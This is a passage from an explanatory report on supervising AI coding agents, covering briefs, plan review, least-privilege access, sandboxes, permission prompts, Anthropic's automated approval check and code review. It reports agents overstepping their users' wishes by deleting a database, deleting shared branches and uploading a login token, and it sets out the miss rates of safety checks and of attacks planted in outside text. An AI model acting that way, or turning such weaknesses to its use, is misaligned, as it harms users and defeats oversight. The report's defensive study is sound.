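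The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report every conflict. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed. But in all 40 projects, the documentation was out of date. A team that is halfway through replacing an old convention may have correct documentation and mostly outdated code, in which case the same sentence would lead agents back to the old convention. Asking agents to report conflicts is useful in both cases.

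Someone still has to correct the file. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project where outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. The code looked fine, and the errors appeared only in testing. A program now warns the project's agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its description hasn't been updated to match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the agent's work with and without the file again whenever the model changes, and notes that the best file is often a shorter one.

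### Correcting the plan before the work

Once the agent has the brief and the background, the developer can ask it for a plan before it changes anything. For the discount field, the plan might name the files to change, the point at which the discount applies and the tests to add. If the plan lets customers combine two codes, which the shop does not allow, she can change one line. If she finds the problem only in the finished code, she has to explain it, wait for a new version and review that too. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Stepping in while the agent was working did not always help either. One participant found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

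A plan review has to prevent only a few redos to be worth the time. In the invented figures from the earlier calculation, redoing the discount field took 60 minutes, and 30% of attempts needed it. If the developer spends five minutes reviewing each plan, she recovers that time when the reviews prevent one redo in every 12 attempts, which lowers the chance of a redo from 30% to about 22%.

A plan review can only catch mistakes that are visible in the plan. In one near miss in Khatri's experiment, the agent was supposed to renew login credentials before they expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. A reader of the plan could have noticed this mistake. In another, the agent built the right kind of optimisation but made an error in it that only testing or a close reading of the code would have revealed.

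Developers also use AI to find gaps in a plan. Some have the agent interview them until it has no more questions. Others ask two models for separate plans and merge the best parts, or have one model criticise the other's plan until they agree. These methods can expose unstated assumptions, but agreement between models proves little about facts that neither has been given. For example, if nobody has mentioned a shop's rule on combining discounts, both models may get it wrong.

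After agreeing the plan, developers often split the work into pieces they can test separately, so that the agent makes fewer decisions without knowing the rest of the system. They also refer the agent back to the plan at each step, because it may lose track of the goal during a long session.

### Written specifications

Specification-driven development takes this further by making a detailed written description the main document from which the agent produces the code. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study settles the product requirements, technical specification, user experience and implementation plan, in that order, before the agent writes any code. The code-hosting company GitHub released Spec Kit, a tool for this way of working, in September 2025. A team describes what it wants in ordinary language, checks the text for inconsistencies and divides the work into tightly defined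 tasks before the agent carries them out.

In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) argues that a model can produce different programs from the same prompt, so a question the specification leaves open may get a different answer each time. Farrag also claims that how carefully the software is specified, rather than the ability of the models, limits the dependability of AI-assisted software. The evidence is a review of 67 sources and a pilot with three teams, which is thin support for such a broad claim. Khatri's agents, by contrast, often failed because they lacked skill at the task.

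Detailed specifications take time to write, become outdated like instruction files, and cannot contain everything. One of the developers Park and colleagues observed said that a plan never captures all of their intent, so the agent guesses the rest, and the wrong guesses show up only in the finished work. A long specification is probably wasted on a prototype that someone will throw away next week. It is more useful for work like the tax correction on old refunds, especially if it includes a dozen past refunds with the right amounts. The agent can then test its work against them, and the developer can check it faster.

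### Limiting what the agent can do

Agents may misread an instruction or lose track of it. One study cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that they follow their instructions less well as a session goes on. They also read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, which may contain commands planted by an attacker. Training agents to ignore these commands makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out. Technical limits still apply when an agent misreads its instructions or follows an attacker's commands. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot send a payment.

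The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access that the task needs. The person setting up the agent starts it with no permissions, then goes through the plan and adds what each step requires, treating permission to read separately from permission to change. This confines mistakes to the systems involved in the task. It also helps to give the agent its own account, so that the firm can see what it did and withdraw its access without locking out an employee. But working out the permissions takes time, and the agent will sometimes stop because it lacks one. After a few such interruptions, people may be tempted to give it access to everything.

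Separating test systems from live ones guards against accidents like the one in which Replit's agent erased a database. The agent works on a copy, preferably with invented customer data, and someone checks the result before transferring it to the live system. The firm has to maintain the copy, and work that succeeds there may still fail in the live system if the two no longer match.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, is a computing environment that contains only what the agent needs. Khatri used a strict one in his experiment. He blocked the agents' outside connections, removed stored passwords and disabled the commands for publishing code, so the agents could not look up the original solution or change the real project. Because of these limits, he had to leave out every task that needed an outside service. Many workplace tasks need one, and each connection a firm opens for the agent weakens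 the isolation.

Limiting the agent to actions that someone can undo also helps. It can save a draft instead of sending an email, or archive a record instead of deleting it. Before larger changes, the system can save a copy of the current state. Lulla and colleagues similarly reset the project to a known state after every task. These precautions take storage space and sometimes an extra step by a person. They don't help once a payment has gone out or confidential data has reached a stranger, so it makes sense to withhold payments and data sharing from the agent or require approval for each one.

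Spending caps stop an agent that keeps working without making progress. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest on the same problem, and that heavier use of the model did not bring more success. A cap close to the average cost would therefore cut off many good runs. Khatri allowed $6 for each Claude Code run, and his overall budget also forced him to drop two demanding tasks for that agent. An agent that can buy things or book advertising needs a separate limit on how much of the company's money it can spend.

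### A worked example with supplier invoices

Suppose that the online shop receives 600 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to prepare them for payment. The head of accounts might write this brief:

> Prepare each new supplier invoice for payment. An invoice is ready when its supplier, quantities and prices match an approved purchase order and a delivery record, and you have saved a draft payment that links to all three documents. Put every other invoice in the exceptions folder and give the reason in one sentence. Do not contact suppliers, change their records or correct invoices.

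The standing instructions hold the details that apply every month. For example, one supplier bills in euros, and the shop accepts price differences of up to $5. The agent then proposes a plan that includes rejecting any second invoice for the same purchase order as a duplicate. The head of accounts knows that large orders often arrive in two deliveries, each with its own invoice. She changes the plan so that the agent also compares invoice numbers and delivery records, and adds this to the standing instructions.

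Next, she and a colleague who runs the shop's computer systems set the limits. They expect the computing for a typical invoice to cost about 10 cents.

| | Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Only the invoice inbox, purchase orders and delivery records | Exposure of payroll data or private email | Staff must forward invoices that arrive elsewhere |
| Change | Only draft payments and the exceptions folder | Tampering with suppliers' bank details | Staff enter genuine changes themselves |
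| Send | No outgoing messages | Leaks and mistaken promises to suppliers | Staff write all queries |
| Spend | No power to release payments; computing capped at 50 cents per invoice and $10 a day | Unapproved payments and endless loops | A person releases each payment and handles unusually long invoices |

The limit on changes matters most if a fraudster sends a forged invoice with a new account number and a note asking the shop to update its records. The brief forbids the update, but the agent might be fooled into trying it. Even then, the payment would still use the old bank details, because the agent's account cannot edit supplier records and the payment system takes the details from those records. The two colleagues have to check that the agent can't type an account number into the draft payment, since that would remove the protection.

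They can test the whole arrangement on last month's invoices, in a copy of the accounts system, and compare the agent's drafts with what the staff paid. If the agent never opens some of the records it has access to, they can remove its access to those records before it handles new invoices. They should also plant a few forged and duplicate invoices among the old ones, since an ordinary month may not contain any.

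## Watching and approving actions while the AI works

An agent with a clear brief, an agreed plan and limited access can still choose a harmful action within those limits. Permission prompts let a person refuse it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer at the online shop can allow each command, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for similar ones.

From the start, Claude Code's default was to require a person's approval for every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this arrangement "purposefully conservative". The person sees each action before it has any effect and doesn't have to configure anything first. The vendor also can't know what a command will do on a particular computer, since a command that clears temporary files in one project may delete source code in another.

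Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

Developers who have to answer approval prompts cannot start a large task and walk away, and answering many prompts causes approval fatigue. Users could avoid this by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to set up and maintain, or by turning the prompts off, which removes the protection. Many turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode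 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written their own rules to let some commands through, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Without a new kind of check, much of the work people gave to Claude Code would realistically have gone unchecked.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that more experienced users use full auto-approve more often and also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between one stop and the next), compared with around 9% for experienced users.

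Experienced users trust the agent more than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise differently. A new user who approves each action can correct the agent at the next approval prompt, so they rarely have to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned those prompts off can only correct the agent mid-run by interrupting it.

The shift to auto-approval probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that the interruption rate stayed the same as users gained experience, both in auto-approved sessions and in the others, and that both kinds of session had the same number of turns on average. To produce the reported averages, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that wide is possible, but something else probably changed too.

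Anthropic suggests two other influences. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's defaults also steered new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they never chose. Separately, the experienced group used the product unusually often. The study followed people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the beginning.

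People sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. A language model sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

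Anthropic interprets the rising interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents. When these developers suspected trouble during a run, it was often because the agent had taken unusually long or the conversation had gone on for too many turns. Both findings could be true if many people interrupt after glancing back from other work. This kind of supervision can catch an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without progress, but it is much less likely to catch a single bad command among many good ones.

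Between August and December 2025, human interventions among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People evidently do not always intervene more as they gain experience, at least when the agent is also improving.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user something. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. These questions are useful because the user doesn't have to be watching, but the agent has to recognise that it is unsure, so it won't ask when it has confidently misunderstood the request. Anthropic cautions that Claude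 may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Handing the approvals to an automated check

Anthropic's auto mode, first offered as a research preview, has a second AI model approve the agent's actions. Reading files and some other routine actions don't need its approval. For everything else, the model reviews what the user has asked for and what the agent is about to do. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence the decision. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates decisions to the user.

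The check has two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reviews whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. With both passes, an agent has one in every 250 safe actions blocked on average, and it can usually find another way to do the same thing.

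The 17% comes from only 52 real cases where an agent overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The company described auto mode at this stage as better for people who had turned the prompts off but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

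Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026, having decided that few people read permission prompts carefully. In its published reasons, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans, but it is weak evidence by itself. A plan contains more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests, and careful reviewers would also approve most commands if most were harmless.

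More direct evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic, through a research firm, hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

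Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the check stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 937, so having a person review every prompt as well would have caught only six more, too few to justify all the interruptions.

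The table also shows that the person and the check tended to miss the same things, presumably because some of the commands looked harmless to both. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it let through, so 110 commands passed both. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts 100, because it assumes the mistakes are unrelated. A team that estimates its protection this way will overestimate it.

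The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue also can't explain the whole problem, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

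### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic paid for the study and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Developers working on their own systems would probably read the prompts more carefully and have a catch rate above 13.6%. But their rate would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode's, and the widespread use of "don't ask again" doesn't suggest that much care.

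The 89% catch rate also means little without the share of harmless actions that the same check would stop, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's article doesn't give that share for the study. The earlier figure of 0.4% is reassuring, but it comes from Anthropic employees' use of an earlier version. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include at least one block, but doesn't say how many were justified.

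Anthropic had a model re-grade real user sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had already flagged for review. The model looked for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

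The harmful share of flagged sessions can differ between two equally safe modes. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 sessions in each mode include ten harmful ones, and that the safety system flags all ten. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions, 10 of the 159 flagged sessions are harmful, or 6.3%. If it flags 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the share is 10 of 417, or 2.4%. Something like this could happen if the safety system flags attempts at dangerous actions, because auto mode would block many of those attempts before they did harm. Auto mode may well have reduced harm, but the comparison can't establish that. Users also chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

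Despite these reservations, the study provides strong evidence that an automated check stops more of the obviously dangerous commands than people do when prompts interrupt them all day. It provides less evidence about how many ambiguous actions the check would stop.

### Tests by others, and OpenAI's version

In April 2026, when auto mode was new, an independent study tested how it handled ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling a user's outdated jobs on a shared computing cluster. The researchers defined exactly which targets the agent was allowed to act on, but these were close to forbidden ones. Auto mode let through about four in five of the unsafe actions and blocked about a fifth of the safe ones. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 with no permission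 checks.

The researchers warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be hard, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. Their test is closer to a hurried colleague asking someone to "clear out the old stuff" and assuming that everyone knows which stuff. Surprisingly, wording the request more precisely did not consistently help, which suggests that supervisors can't rely on careful phrasing alone. Removing the agent's access to other people's jobs is safer.

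*Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 comparison by Wu, Chen and colleagues, tested a different kind of automated check. The system ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, then gave a model a short report of what the command had changed, read or tried to send. If the model rejected the command, the system restored the copy to its earlier state and gave the agent the reason. A person could use the same report, since a command's effects are usually easier to judge than its text, especially when it starts a program the developer has never opened.

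On 682 development tasks with a built-in hazard, harm occurred in 19.7% with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with the trial run. Auto mode ran inside Claude Code, but the other two did not. In a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in check with their own, and harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the checking model was Anthropic's, so the results do not describe the product as customers use it. The researchers were also testing their own method. Still, the check was quick, with a typical approval taking about three seconds. The main restriction is that the isolated copy must have no working connection to the outside, because a trial run can't take back an email or a payment.

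Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the check, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether text from outside sources could turn an agent against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts on the same models succeeded on average, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance and is little evidence of how well the check works.

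In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have gone ahead, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about attacks. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

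OpenAI's Codex agent works in a sandbox and has to request approval when it needs to do something outside it. If Auto-review is switched on, a second agent reviews the request instead of a person. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect. If it refuses, the first agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI stresses in its documentation that Auto-review changes who reviews a request and does not expand what the agent may do.

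OpenAI keeps the two roles separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. Companies don't usually let employees approve their own expenses for the same reason. Trajectory Labs also tested Auto-review. With it, 5.83% of the attempts against OpenAI's model succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access. The check made a larger difference for OpenAI's model than for Claude, but OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the result.

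### What to leave for a person to approve

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party manual, records that by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted sessions and those configured for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode.

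Extending the check to other apps goes beyond the published evidence, which comes from a study of coding commands and which Anthropic describes as specific to Claude Code. The check may work just as well in email or a calendar, but work there is often harder to test and undo than code.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people in one study missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them and know that each one matters. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and its early-session result is discouraging.

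The choice for a team is roughly this:

| | What the person does | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Reads each command before it runs | Short jobs on a live system, or a first trial of an unfamiliar agent | Attention fades, and the agent can't work alone |
| Approve a short list of serious actions | Reads only the kinds of action the team has named | Long tasks with a few steps that nobody can undo | Dangerous actions missing from the list get no human review |
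| Monitor, with the power to stop | Looks in on the work and interrupts if it goes wrong | Work in which mistakes build up slowly or can be reversed | The person has to notice in time |

For most long tasks, reviewing only the actions on the short list is probably the best use of a person's attention. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, the service other firms use to build their own agents, were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 250 actions would contain two irreversible ones. If the developer spends ten seconds on each of 250 prompts, she uses about 42 minutes and reads very little. If she instead spends five minutes on each of the two irreversible actions, she saves half an hour. But the 0.8% is a model's estimate across many kinds of agent, and some reversible actions are also serious, such as taking the shop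 offline on a busy afternoon, so each team has to work out its own list.

The prompts that remain should give the person enough information to judge the action. A bare command is hard to assess even for someone paying attention. A prompt could instead state which records will change, how many, and whether a copy exists, much like the effects report in Wu and colleagues' system. The team can leave the other actions to access limits and an automated check.

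Monitoring is the approach best supported by how people already behave. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. But monitoring only helps if someone looks, and it gives no protection against an action that takes a second and can't be undone. It therefore works better alongside a short list of actions that need approval than in place of one. If an agent is adding a discount field to a shop's checkout page, the developer might let it edit and test a copy of the shop without prompts, check after 20 minutes whether it is stuck, and personally approve the command that publishes the new page to customers.

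## Reviewing finished work when there is too much to read

Approving an agent's actions one at a time can stop it from deleting a database, but does little to show whether the finished code is good. Software teams check this in code review, where a colleague reads the pull request, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for changes. Michael Fagan described the formal version at IBM in 1976, with meetings and assigned roles. Most teams now use a lighter version, in which reviewers read changes when they have time.

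Teams review code to find defects, but also to share knowledge and responsibility. A reviewer who has read the code can repair it while its author is on holiday, and two people have accepted it instead of one. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises research at Microsoft which found that finding defects was a main reason for reviewing, but not what reviewers did most reliably. Most of their comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. A team that counts only the bugs that review catches will therefore underestimate what it loses when people stop reading the code.

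### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines the results using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

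The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If one developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be about 20 percentage points. Simply comparing AI users with other developers would have been misleading because the early adopters were already much more productive.

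Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Very little changed at the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, which is less than the raw doubling because it excludes the effect of company-wide changes. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

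The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, and the load per reviewer doubled. Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
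|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People did more substantive reviewing even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. If the percentages start from the same baseline as the volume figures, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a commented human review rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

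The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this of people who had run out of time, although an approval without comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide merge times improved because more changes were merged without a commented review.

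### What flat revert rates show

He and his colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect a general increase in activity rather than a need to clean up after the AI-written changes.

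This is good evidence against the fear that unread code would soon break things in obvious ways. If a new checkout page stops customers from paying, someone will notice within hours and undo the change. It is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to notice. If the code that calculates discounts rounds some prices up by a cent, nobody may notice for months, and by then a developer will probably write a correction instead of undoing the original change. Code that works but is hard to modify may never be reverted. And when fewer people read the code, they notice fewer faults, which by itself would lower the revert rate.

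The number of reverts can also rise while the revert rate falls. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. A team that wants to know more could trace each serious fault back to the change that introduced it and record whether a person had read that change.

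### Why reviewers read less closely

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked for explanations in practitioners' writing. They gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then used these labels to build a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

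Its main causal chain starts when agents produce more than reviewers can absorb, so reviewers read less deeply and catch less. AI-written code also tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less careful. Often nobody can explain why the code is the way it is, so the reviewer has to work out the intent before judging the result. Shallow reading leaves the team with a poorer understanding of its own code, which makes the next review harder. Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, but also more slowly.

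The researchers present this as a theory to test. The texts record beliefs, some from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the texts. Practitioners also disagree about whether automated review improves quality and security, and whether stricter review rules slow a team down. The theory plausibly holds that delay increases when rules send every change to a person and decreases when they reserve human review for risky changes.

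Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because the reviewers also commented less. But better code would also get fewer comments, and they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved.

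Agarwal and colleagues' own count on GitHub seems to conflict with this finding. Over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Both findings can be true, because a project can have someone review every change while each reviewer looks less closely. The count also depends on who qualifies as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had assigned it to the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work, and otherwise it gets less.

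### What reviewers say has changed

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others at the same large multinational software company in July and August 2026. About 9% of those invited to the survey responded. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

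The survey asked about changes in smaller groups of people who had worked as developers before AI-written code arrived. Of 322 such people, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools now fix small faults, which leaves them time for larger questions. Others could no longer read every line. The 71% includes both kinds of reviewer, so it doesn't measure progress.

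Other answers suggest that much of the shift was involuntary. Among respondents, 47% said they had become more likely to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they had become less likely to. Similarly, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said it had become less common. Reviewing also felt less like a chance to mentor the author to 62% of respondents, so some of the knowledge sharing is disappearing too.

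Keeping up with the volume of work to review had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. People who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up than people who didn't, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so the result doesn't show that AI review is useless. Of those who answered the question, 78% thought AI had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster. But AI review also creates work, since 89% of those who described how they handled AI comments said they checked whether the comments were valid. Managers shouldn't expect an AI reviewer alone to clear the backlog.

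The survey also asked which changes in working practice had helped most. These are some of the answers:

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the change's purpose and main decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
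| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Familiar practices have an advantage in such a ranking. Blocking large changes ranks low partly because few people had seen it tried. The answers also record what developers found helpful, and nobody measured whether these practices reduced faults.

### The dispute over human review

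Some companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also list OpenAI among the companies building "software factories", in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, require human review of every pull request in their guidelines, citing security and the need for a person to be responsible.

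Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues against mandatory human review. He says people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives false assurance. He adds that human reviewers can't keep pace with agents, and that review becomes even more of a formality as the queue grows. In his view, a separate agent can read the whole project, run the tests and apply the same scrutiny at any hour. His objection is mostly to human review of routine changes, since he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

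His paper contains no new data, and much of its evidence concerns agents' success at fixing problems that somebody has already described, which is a different task from finding an unknown fault in someone else's work. His point about false assurance also supports giving reviewers less to read as much as it supports doing without them.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

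The 64.2% is impressive because human reviewers had presumably missed those bugs. But the agent also missed a fifth of the bugs that ordinary reviewers had caught, so each finds bugs that the other misses. The test does not count false alarms, which matter to anyone reading the comments. Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. Most companies' code is private, so they should expect results closer to these.

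A benchmark cannot settle the argument about responsibility and shared knowledge. Monperrus replies that agents can explain a change whenever someone asks, though he accepts that teams would need mentoring and pair programming to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. But an explanation only helps people who read it, and reviewers already have too little time to read.

The evidence doesn't seem to support either banning human review or requiring a person to approve every change. AI reviewers still miss too much to be the only check on code that handles payments or personal data. But when approval is required, people can click to approve a change without reading it, and the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study suggest that many do.

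### Reducing what people have to read

Most teams can combine several ways of removing faults before a colleague starts reading. It is easiest to start with the author, who reads the whole change, runs the tests, asks an AI reviewer for comments, addresses them and writes a few sentences explaining the change's purpose. One engineering manager in Newman and colleagues' study asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

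An author who has misunderstood the task will approve the wrong solution, however carefully they check it. Some authors don't really check the work and only pass messages between the reviewer and their agent. One interviewee described trying to coach an AI through the author, with all the responsibility falling on the reviewer. AI review comments can also sound sensible but be wrong, and authors who act on them introduce new faults.

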